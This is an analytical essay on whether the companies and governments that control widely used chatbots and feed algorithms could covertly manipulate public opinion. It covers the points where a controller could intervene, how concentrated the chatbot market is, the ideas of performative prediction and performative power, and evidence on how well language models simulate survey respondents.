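# Mass Manipulation by the Few Who Control Large Predictive Models

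## What is the worry, and what would have to be true?

The worry is that the people who control widely used AI systems could use that control to change what large numbers of others believe or do. These are mainly the companies that build the systems and the governments that can compel those companies. A company with a popular chatbot or news feed can change a product that many people already use, while an outside propagandist who writes fake news with a chatbot must still find readers for it. In May 2025, for example, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or their sinuses, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

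The worry is older than chatbots. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that with enough prior data, algorithms could send each person the input most likely to influence that person. At the time, the most obvious candidates for doing this were advertisers and social networks. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, gave an early statement of the worry for models that write. They pointed out that a model also prompts its user, because its replies and suggested phrasings shape what the user writes and asks next. Technology companies wanted to put such a model in front of every application, funded by advertising. Social scientists had also begun to use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, in one case for $29, so someone who controls a model might test a message on simulated people before sending it to real ones.

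Chaudhary and Penn use Cicero as their proof of concept. Cicero is a Meta system that played the negotiation game Diplomacy at human level by choosing a plan and then writing messages to further it. They argue about what existing parts could do in combination, but they ran no experiment to test whether the combination works, and they concede that the scientific basis for simulated respondents is unclear.

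### Two kinds of predictive model

A predictive model is a system that has learned from data to predict something. A language model predicts the next words of a text, and a chatbot is a language model trained further to answer questions. Other predictive models forecast what a person will click, buy, believe or do. A feed algorithm uses such forecasts to select and order the posts a user sees.

One company can hold both and connect them. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes a separate system that picks ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", using the current conversation and, if the user has personalisation switched on, signals from past chats. Another model estimates whether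 a user is under 18 from signals such as when they usually use ChatGPT and which topics they discuss. OpenAI states that, under rules it has set for itself, advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's answers and political ads are not currently allowed.

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 people's exchanges with its chatbot, which more than a billion people use each month, would help to decide which posts and ads they see. Someone who chats about hiking may be shown hiking groups. In the announcement, Meta promised not to use conversations about politics, religion or health to choose ads, but it made no such promise about posts. Naidu (2025) notes in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Instagram's revised privacy policy also lets Meta use information from its other products to personalise the chatbot.

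### Where a controller can intervene

The deepest intervention is in the training data. If a developer filters an event or a school of thought out of the text, the model cannot bring it up unless later training or the conversation supplies it. In *Position*, a paper on how censors could use the methods that make models well behaved, Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out that blocking keywords is fairly easy, but removing a viewpoint takes a second model that can recognise it. Either way, the developer has to train from scratch, which few organisations can afford. Censorship can also affect models whose makers didn't intend it. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that Western chatbots withhold information when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has heavily shaped the text available in that language.

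Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, costs less. In the usual method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and more training pushes the chatbot toward answers that the second model scores highly. Whoever chooses those people can choose ones who share a slant, and in newer methods that rely on written guidelines, rewriting the guidelines is enough. Post-training can also make a model more convincing in general. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training a fairly small model on pairs of claims and arguments made it better at changing attitudes, with a moderate effect of 0.30 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's attitudes ordinarily vary).

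Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these methods a developer used. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which will not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, as an example of what selective training data can do. Training the model to decline a list of questions in post-training would produce the same refusal.

The system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot before the user's first message, is the easiest place to intervene. Anyone with access to the running product can edit it in ordinary language. The edit doesn't change the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so restoring the old text undoes it. Velez and colleagues used a system prompt to make a chatbot argue subtly for or against a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. A second model checked the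 replies, and when it flagged a closing paragraph about basic income as forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

Many chatbots search the web and write their answers from what they find. The operator decides which sites the search covers and which of them come first, and can slant the answers through those choices. This slant is hard to spot because every citation may be genuine and accurately reported, so a reader would have to know about the pages that were left out.

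Ranking determines what people see without having asked. In simplified form, a feed algorithm might score each post like this:

score = (weight of a click × predicted chance of a click) + (weight of a share × predicted chance of a share)

Suppose a click counts 1 and a share counts 10. A post with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.30, so it ranks below a post with chances of 10% and 3%, which scores 0.40. If the owner cuts the weight of a share to 3, the first post ranks higher, with 0.23 against 0.19. The users' tastes have not changed, and users see nothing on the screen about the new weight. The news items and suggested questions on chatbots' home screens are similar.

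### Who can intervene

A privileged actor is a person or organization that can change, direct or see into a model in ways ordinary users cannot. An ordinary user sees only her own conversation or feed. She usually cannot read the system prompt, see the answers other people got, or tell whether she is talking to the same model as last week.

The owner can order a change at any of these points and choose not to announce it. An engineer with deployment rights might be able to edit a system prompt alone, if nobody else has to approve the edit, but retraining a large model takes a lot of computing power and the help of colleagues, who would probably notice.

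Governments seldom adjust the models themselves, but they can require companies to do so and can ban the alternatives. China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of the prompts to decline concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according to Ball and Hackemann. They also describe how the Trump administration has pushed companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion.

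A favoured customer is a business or agency that gets terms others do not, such as a specially trained version of the model or fewer restrictions on its use. It can normally use the model to influence only its own users. If OpenAI's account is right, ordinary advertisers on ChatGPT are not favoured customers, because they receive only total views and clicks and cannot influence the answers.

### Persuasion and manipulation

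Persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving reasons or information that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is harder to define. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, call it hidden influence, in which one person intentionally steers another's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The weakness may be common to most people, like the urge to follow a crowd, or particular to one, like money trouble. On their account, manipulation harms the process of deciding, so secretly steering someone toward a better diet does some harm even if the benefit outweighs it. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, objects that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, and that anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy needs empirical evidence for it.

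*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) points out that people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though they are hard to miss. These cases are a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Accounts that define it as trickery or as pressure also have counterexamples. The safest definition for judging what controllers of models do is a broad one, which counts influence as manipulation if it is hidden, or if it works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons.

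A chatbot that tells the user it will argue for a basic income, and then does so, is using overt persuasion. The user can check its claims or close the window. If it made dishonest claims, such as invented statistics, that would be deception even though it had been open about its aim.

A chatbot can also have a slant that nobody discloses. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that a speech was well received and contained controversial claims. The speaker comes off better if the sentence ends with the applause than if it ends with the controversy, even though the words are the same. Either version is defensible, so the slant shows only when someone compares many answers on matched topics from left and right, which an ordinary user has no reason to do. If a controller put the slant there, it is a form of manipulation called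 covert persuasion, in which the chatbot slips a view into answers about something else. But a slant can also arise by accident from the training text, in which case it influences readers in the same way without anyone manipulating them.

If angry political posts get more clicks, a feed algorithm designed to maximize clicks may show more of them and harden users' views as a side effect. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intent, so it would not cover this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses. One can drop the requirement of intent, say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense, or fault designers who took too little care over how their system affects people. The last response seems the most useful for questions about control, because an owner who learns of the hardening from the company's own data, and leaves the feed unchanged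 because clicks bring in money, can no longer call the effect accidental.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) separates the loss of autonomy from two other concerns: that chatbots will tilt the political balance undemocratically, and that they will move people's views in directions unrelated to the truth. A chatbot that was entirely open about its aims could still do either.

### The argument in five premises

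Spelled out, the worry is an argument with five premises.

1. A few models reach most people.
2. Each exposure to a model can change views or behaviour.
3. Those who control the models can alter them privately.
4. Someone with that control has a motive to use it.
5. Detection and correction fail, or come too late.

If all of these conditions hold, a small number of people could change a population's opinions or behavior before the population found out. The conditions must all hold for the same model and the same controller. An owner with strong views but few users is not a threat on this scale, and neither is an engineer whose colleagues reverse the edit the same day.

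A chatbot's total number of users can overstate its political reach. A billion people may use it while very few ever raise a given political topic with it, and Velez and colleagues make this point against the more alarming readings of earlier research. The size of the effect needed depends on the aim. Changing the views of a whole country takes a large effect, but in a race at 50.5% to 49.5%, moving one voter in a hundred from the leader to the other candidate reverses the result. Censorship needs no persuasive skill, because people who are never told a fact may not learn that there was anything to argue about.

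A company's motive for manipulating people may be as ordinary as an interest in a particular policy. Velez and colleagues chose basic income for their experiment partly because AI companies have an interest in it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. The researchers think a company is more likely to push a policy like this than a position on abortion, where it has no obvious stake.

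The argument requires a form of influence that is both strong enough to matter and hard enough to detect, and this is probably its weakest point. A chatbot that argues at length can change minds, but its users see it happening, and Velez and colleagues expect regulators and customers to react. Occasional hints are much harder to catch but may also have very little effect.

### How researchers measure an effect

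Studies of influence report their results in percentage points or standard deviations. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so support that rises from 40% to 42% has risen by 2 points. A standard deviation measures how much attitudes vary between people, and a change in the average attitude can be expressed as a fraction of it. Suppose people rate a policy from 1 to 5 and the standard deviation of their ratings is 1.4. A message that raises the average rating by 0.14 then has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size raises support for a policy from 50% to about 54%, but from 10% to only about 12%, because fewer people are close to switching from no to yes when support is that low.

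Converting a shift in attitudes into a shift in votes is less exact with real data. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one overtly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, which was 0.49 points on a five-point scale and 21 percentage points in an imagined ballot. If attitudes followed a bell curve, the shift in the ballot would be 14 points at most. The difference probably arises because the researchers based the ballot on a single question and counted neutral answers as votes against, so one step on the scale could change a vote.

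The measured effect also depends on where the measurement takes place. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, randomly assign some of them to discuss a set topic with a persuasive chatbot, and ask for their views soon afterwards. This measures the effect of such a conversation once it happens. In a field experiment, researchers randomise something in people's ordinary use, such as which version of a chatbot they have for two months, and compare the whole groups, including people who never discussed the topic. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only one user in twenty ever has it, the survey experiment will measure an effect of 10 points and the field experiment an average effect of half a point.

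The field figure is the relevant one for estimating what a company could do to its entire user base. Survey experiments can also underestimate the effect, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge, because participants meet an unfamiliar chatbot only once. A commercial chatbot may have its user's trust and a memory of past conversations, and it can return to a subject for weeks.

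## How few actors control the models that people use?

Most chatbot users rely on chatbots run by a few companies, but it is less clear that those chatbots reach most people. OpenAI said in November 2026 that about 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, roughly one person in seven worldwide. Google announced in August that its chatbot, Gemini, had passed 1 billion monthly users. Both counts appear in International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). The counts are hard to compare because someone who opens Gemini once a month is included in Google's total but might not be included in a weekly one.

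The best survey evidence comes from the United States. In a February survey by the Pew Research Center, about half of adults used chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Politics seems to be a small part of this use. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August, up from 9% a year earlier, but 65% never did and only 1% preferred chatbots as a source. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% had asked a chatbot about the elections.

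Search engines put AI text in front of many more people. Google and Bing now place a short AI-written summary above many of their results, and 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes (Eddy, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 2026). In February, six in ten told Pew that they read them. Google is by far the most popular search engine, so the model that writes its summaries probably reaches more people in the US than any other language model, and most of those readers never chose to use a chatbot.

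### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all companies in a market. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly, with a 100% share, scores 100² = 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000.

The analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026) calculates each assistant's share from its unique users on phones and the web. In May 2026 ChatGPT had 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Tech Digest adds that Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Meta AI each had less than 5%. The three leaders contribute:

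46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026

The other 15.6% of the market adds almost nothing to the index if many tiny companies share it, and about 75 if three companies have nearly 5% each. The index is therefore between about 3,030 and 3,100, the same as for a market split equally among slightly more than three companies. Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The chatbot market exceeds both this threshold and the previous one of 2,500. The agencies use these thresholds to judge mergers, mainly out of concern for prices and competition, so a high index is only a rough guide to political influence.

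The result depends heavily on the measure. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* gives shares of web visits, estimated by the traffic analysts Similarweb. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers six chatbots and counts each time someone opens the website or app.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index | Source of shares |
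|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits, February 2025 | 75.7% | 5.7% | not given | at least 5,760 | The Decoder |
| Web visits, February 2026 | 61.7% | 24.4% | 3.3% | about 4,440 | The Decoder |
| Users, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,030 to 3,100 | Tech Newsday |
| Sessions, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | over 6,600 | EconoTimes |

Counting users gives equal weight to someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and someone who tries Gemini once a month. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that the average ChatGPT user spends about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. If those averages hold for all the users Sensor Tower counted in May, ChatGPT accounts for about 70% of the time people spend with the three.

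Session counts and time spent are probably better measures than user counts of how often an owner could slip something into an answer. Web visits alone are a poor measure. ChatGPT had 5.35 billion web visits in February but more than 61 billion web and app sessions in September, so most of its use happens in the app.

### What market shares leave out

ChatGPT's share of users fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* shows ChatGPT's share of web traffic dropping from about 76% to about 53% in a year. But OpenAI's ability to influence a population depends more on the size of its audience than on its market share, and ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by a third, from 900 million in February to 1.2 billion in November.

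Many people also use more than one assistant, so the shares understate how many people each one reaches. Pew found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, with 44% using ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 14% Meta AI, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*. So about nine in ten American chatbot users use ChatGPT, and the average user has tried about two of the four. The app-data firm Apptopia found less overlap, with only one AI user in five using several apps, as Nolan reports in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (2026). The figures may differ because people can use Copilot and Meta AI inside other products without installing a separate app. People who use two assistants can notice when one gives a slanted answer, but only if they ask both the same question.

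The index also does not count any other ways an assistant's owner has to reach people. eMarketer's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* lists the products that contain ChatGPT's rivals. Google has built Gemini into Search, Gmail, Android phones and the Chrome browser. Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows, and Meta AI runs inside Facebook and Instagram. Grok is part of X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns.

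Sensor Tower gives Meta AI less than 5% of the market, yet Meta claims more than a billion monthly users for it, probably because most of them use it inside Meta's other apps. Adding a billion users to Sensor Tower's totals would lower the concentration index to roughly 2,400 or 2,500. The market would look less concentrated, even though Meta also controls the feeds those users scroll through.

Google has a similar double role, because it runs both Gemini and a search engine that people use to check answers. eMarketer's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95% overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's. Checking a ChatGPT answer on Google provides a second opinion from a different company, but when someone checks a Gemini answer there, Google both supplies the answer and ranks the websites used to check it, even if those websites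 are independent.

It is hard to tell how far chatbots have replaced search. An OpenAI product lead said ChatGPT gets about 20% as many search-like questions as Google, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), but that count includes every question that leads ChatGPT to search the web. One industry report dropped its comparison of chatbots and search because the comparison was no longer reliable (Southern, *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, 2026).

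### Why control concentrates

In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) explains that AI systems, including feeds and chatbots, maximise some measurable objective, such as clicks or the ratings people give to answers. Different people would choose different objectives, but in practice the choice belongs to whoever controls what Kasy calls the "means of prediction": data, computing power, expertise and energy. For language models, Kasy thinks the owner's values enter most directly in post-training.

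These inputs are concentrated partly because of scaling laws, the regular patterns that link a model's errors to its size and the amount of data it learns from. Kasy cites one from researchers at Google DeepMind, which has this form:

error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of training text. A and B are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict language perfectly. Doubling N shrinks the middle term by about 21%, and doubling D shrinks the last term by about 18%. To halve both terms, a developer needs nearly 8 times as many weights and 12 times as much text. This takes about 90 times as much computing, which grows roughly with the product of N and D.

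Companies that believed in these laws spent heavily. OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by February 2026 and spent much of it on computing. Kasy argues that the race shut out universities and other non-commercial developers, and that clever design alone could not have won it.

People can do little to weaken this control by withholding their own data. In Kasy's example, a health insurer learns from volunteers' records which visible traits go with a disease. It can then refuse everyone who has those traits, including people who never shared their data. Social networks also keep users because leaving would mean losing their contacts. Kasy considers this lock-in artificial, since platforms could let users connect with people on other networks, as telephone companies do.

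Chatbots have less of this lock-in. A user doesn't get better answers when her friends use the same chatbot, although she may not want to lose its memory of her past conversations. That may help explain why rivals have caught up so quickly. Gemini's share of web visits more than quadrupled in the year to February 2026, and Claude's rose from under 2% to 11.7% in the year to October. In the United States, Claude's 14.8% was close to Gemini's 16.5%.

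Under the scaling law, a rival can also stay fairly close to the leader with much less computing power. If it has a tenth of the leader's computing power and divides it well between model size and data, the reducible part of its error (everything except E) is only about 1.4 times as large as the leader's. A better training method could make up some of that difference.

Still, the companies that caught up had large resources. Google has more data than almost anyone, and Anthropic has raised billions of dollars. Grok, backed by the world's richest man, increased its share of chatbot app use from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026, and then its growth stalled. These gains are evidence that no company's lead is safe, which counts against any theory that the largest company must keep pulling ahead. But they fit well with Kasy's claim that only those who control the inputs can compete. Open-weight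 models, which others can download and alter, are one possible way to compete without that control.

### Companies, people and products

The number of companies is a poor measure of how many people can change what a model tells its users. A large company might require several departments to approve every edit to the system prompt, while a smaller rival might let its owner order one overnight. The smaller company would then pose the greater risk to each of its users. Analytics firms can estimate ChatGPT's audience from outside, but they can't count the employees who have permission to edit it.

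There are also far more AI products than models behind them. Nolan points out that figures for apps and websites leave out the models that businesses build into their own services. In a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, Anthropic had about a third of this business market, OpenAI had 25% and Google about 20%. A bank's helpline, a homework app and a legal search tool could all run on the same model, and their users would have little reason to suspect it. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so Copilot and ChatGPT, two of the best-known assistants, are not fully independent of each other.

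When products share a model, they tend to share its mistakes. Suppose three products each answer 10% of questions incorrectly. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on about one question in a thousand. If all three pass the question to the same model and repeat its answer, they will be wrong together on one question in ten. A user who checks all three would find that they agree and become more confident in the mistake. Different system prompts and search results would reduce the overlap, but probably not by much when the fault is in the training data.

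The same goes for deliberate changes. If OpenAI slanted a model in post-training, the slant would reach every product that used that version of the model, including those under other brand names, whereas an edit to ChatGPT's own system prompt would not affect other companies' products.

### When several providers help

Having several independent providers makes it much harder to mislead everyone at once, but it doesn't reduce every kind of risk. Suppose that a monopolist has a 5% chance each year of covertly slanting its chatbot. If five independent companies split the market equally instead, and each has the same 5% chance, the average share of users exposed each year is still 5%. But the chance that all users are exposed in the same year falls from 5% to about one in three million, while the chance that at least some of them are exposed rises from 5% to about 23%.

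The smaller ones are easier to deal with. A journalist can put the same question to all five chatbots and see which answer stands out, and dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot. Some evidence suggests that they would. After OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, people deleted the ChatGPT app at about three times the usual rate in one week of March 2026. Many of them seem to have moved to Claude, and Huang links this to Anthropic's refusal of a Pentagon partnership. From 1 to 5 March, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT.

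The effect was limited, since ChatGPT soon regained its lead in downloads and passed a billion monthly app users in May. The users who left were also reacting to public news, and they would have had no such reason to leave over a slant that nobody had noticed. Even a slant that reaches only a fifth of users might change the result of a very close election.

The calculation also assumes that the five companies' failures are independent. They might not be, because developers train their models on much the same text. Kasy describes the training data of large language models as essentially the entire internet, so any bias common online could turn up in all of them. For example, Chinese censorship affects Western chatbots' answers in Simplified Chinese. If four of the five chatbots share a bias, the one without it will look like the outlier.

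Companies might also agree to favour the same position, though an agreement among five of them would be hard to keep secret. A shared interest is a more plausible cause, because it requires no agreement. Every AI company has a stake in how governments regulate AI, so each could slant its models' answers on that subject in the same direction without coordinating. Competition for users would do little to prevent this unless users noticed and cared.

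A single government with power over all the providers would undo most of the benefit of having several. If it had a 1% chance each year of compelling all five to slant their answers, the chance of everyone being exposed at once would be at least 1%, thousands of times higher than if the companies acted independently. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, and together they had 84.4% of the market in Sensor Tower's figures for May. If the index grouped companies by the government that can compel them, it would be at least 7,100.

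## How does predicting people help someone steer them?

A company that reaches a billion people still has to work out what to show them if it wants to change what they do. Predictive models can help with this choice. Suppose a model estimates ŷ(x, m), the chance that a person with known traits x will vote yes in a referendum after seeing message m. The traits might include the person's age, district and past clicks. The controller runs the model once for each available message and sends the person the message with the highest estimate:

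chosen message = the m that makes ŷ(x, m) largest

A feed algorithm predicts which posts a user will click and ranks them accordingly. The platform records every click but almost never learns how a user voted. A controller trying to win a referendum would therefore need a stand-in for the vote, such as what users later write about the subject, and a poor stand-in would lead to poor choices.

### Behaviour and effects

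Predicting what people will do is different from predicting what a message will do to them. Take two invented voters, Ana and Ben. Ana will vote yes with a probability of 90% whatever anyone shows her. Ben's probability is 50% if he sees nothing and 58% if he sees the message. A model that forecasts votes correctly gives Ana the higher score, so a controller who sent the message to the likeliest supporters would waste it on her. The useful quantity is the difference the message makes:

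effect = ŷ(x, m) − ŷ(x, no message)

This is 0 for Ana and 8 percentage points for Ben. Sending the message to 1,000 people like Ana gains nothing, and sending it to 1,000 people like Ben gains about 80 votes.

A model can learn to forecast votes from ordinary records, but the same records can be misleading about whether a message changes votes. If a feed has mostly shown a message to people who already favoured yes, the people who saw it will vote yes more often than the rest, even if the message did nothing. The standard remedy is to show the message to a random half of a group and compare the two halves. A platform's owner can do this inside its own product, with as many messages as it likes. An outside propagandist depends on the testing tools the platform offers, and usually sees less of what people do afterwards.

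### Performative prediction

Acting on a prediction can also change the thing predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Recommendations similarly shape the tastes that later recommendations have to predict.

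Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with what they call performative risk, the model's average error on the data that arise once people have reacted to that model. The two can favour different models, as their example of a biased coin shows. Here the coin could stand for a user who may or may not click on a video. Suppose the user's chance of clicking is 70% plus a small push from the model:

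prediction = 0.5 + θ

true chance of a click = 0.7 + 0.1 × θ

The model's owner, who chooses θ, would naturally set it to 0.2 if ignoring the push. The model then predicts 70%, but the true chance is 72%. When the owner retrains the model to predict 72%, the chance rises to 72.2%, and after a few more rounds prediction and behaviour agree at about 72.2%. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable.

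Yet the model with the smallest error predicts 75%. That prediction is too high, because the true chance only rises to 72.5%, but it makes the user's behaviour slightly less random and therefore easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.2006 to 0.2000. If the push were twice as strong, the best prediction would be 83% and the user would click 77% of the time. A company that tried out different models on its users to find the most accurate one could end up steering them, even if accuracy were its only aim.

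Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining eventually settles down if the error measure is well behaved and people react only mildly to changes in the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extended this to models that strongly influence people. If some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a video, then retraining with a suitable penalty on extreme settings converges on the direction of that part. This is mildly reassuring about systems that companies retrain routinely, but it doesn't protect against an owner who has picked an outcome and is looking for a model that brings it about.

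### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this influence into a measure of a company's power. Performative power is the largest average change in people's data or behaviour that a firm can cause by changing its algorithm:

P = the maximum, over all changes f, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do after change f, and dist is the distance between the two. The E stands for the expected value, since nobody's reaction is certain. Imagine a platform with four viewers and two possible changes to its feed, and measure the hours of political video each viewer watches in a week:

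| Viewer | Now | After change A | After change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average distance from now | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If these are the only changes available, the platform's performative power is 1 hour a week. A real platform's performative power is hard to find because nobody can try every possible change, but the average distance for any single change gives a lower bound.

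Performative power has an advantage over market shares, which vary widely with what analysts choose to count. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), points out that it needs no definition of the market and applies to outcomes other than prices. But someone has to measure how people react, which is easiest for the company itself.

Performative power also has a drawback for questions about opinion. It counts movement in every direction, so a firm could score highly and still be unable to move people the same way, which it would need to do to win a vote. Under change B, for example, the first viewer watches two hours less and the third watches two hours more, so the total stays at ten.

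Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering people instead of fitting its model to their existing behaviour. In their theoretical model, people adjust their behaviour to get a better result from a predictor. A monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most performative power. Competition reduces that power, and two firms with interchangeable services can be enough to bring it to zero. But these people understand what the predictor rewards and respond rationally, so the result is weak evidence about a slant that users can't see.

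### How well models imitate individuals

Live tests on users can leak, so a controller who wanted to keep an experiment secret could first run it on simulated people, by giving a language model a description of someone and asking how that person would react.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The first version of the paper reported that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

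Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a newer model. Given both the interview and a set of survey answers, it matched participants' answers on 72.8% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Participants themselves repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. With only demographic facts such as age, race and party, the model got 60.4% right, hardly better than choosing the most common answer every time (59.3%). A detailed record of a person therefore improves prediction a good deal. A chatbot that remembers its conversations may collect similar material in ordinary use, even though few people would give a long interview to someone who wanted to manipulate them.

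*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results. It used people's answers to more than 500 questions to build a simulated version of each person, called a "digital twin", then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On an accuracy scale where random answers scored 0.629, the twins scored 0.748 and simulations based on demographics alone scored 0.746, so the 500 answers added almost nothing by that measure.

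*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) helps explain why simulations can look good on one measure and bad on another. It splits every answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from that average. Across four datasets, the models' predictions accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variation in the deviations, and predicting the average for everyone scored better than the models. Much of the models' apparent skill at imitating individuals was skill at predicting averages. About 61% of the variation in the deviations persisted when people answered the same questions again some four weeks later, so the deviations weren't just noise.

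Two further results from Ahn and colleagues are more worrying than their headline result. First, on ten questions about support for policies, the model captured roughly a quarter of the stable differences in how people answered particular questions, compared with under 1% on 29 other questions. Political opinions tend to go together, so a few of them can be used to predict others. Second, in one dataset, a simple statistical method given other people's answers to the same question explained 15% of the deviations, compared with 5% for the language model. Platforms have this kind of data, because thousands of users react to the same post before the next user sees it.

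Training on records of behaviour can also make language models better at predicting people. Researchers built Centaur, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, by further training a language model on people's choices in psychology experiments. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes models trained on large behavioural datasets as predicting cognition at a human level across a wide range of experiments. The paper's own simulated people were only modestly good at predicting reactions on social media. Choices in a laboratory task are probably easier to predict than responses to a political post, which depend heavily on what else the reader has seen that day.

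Simulated people were also more rational than real ones in studies by Peng and colleagues and by Park and colleagues. In Park's economic games, even the interviews did not help. Someone who tested messages on simulated people might therefore underrate the ones that work by exploiting a human weakness.

### How well models imitate populations

A controller interested in public opinion might not care whether predictions about individuals are accurate, as long as the totals are. The accuracy of the totals varies with the question. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics and about 50% for guessing. The system needs no interviews and can run on a laptop, so the companies that control the largest models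 are not the only ones that can make such predictions.

The Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. One of its chapters, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. A controller who relied on them might waste effort on divisions that are smaller than they appear.

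Simulations seem to do best on questions that pollsters ask often. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that, in 14 races, simulated polls had a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the two main parties, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. Verasight, which published both analyses, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the models partly repeat published polls, and a controller gains little from forecasts of opinions that have already been reported.

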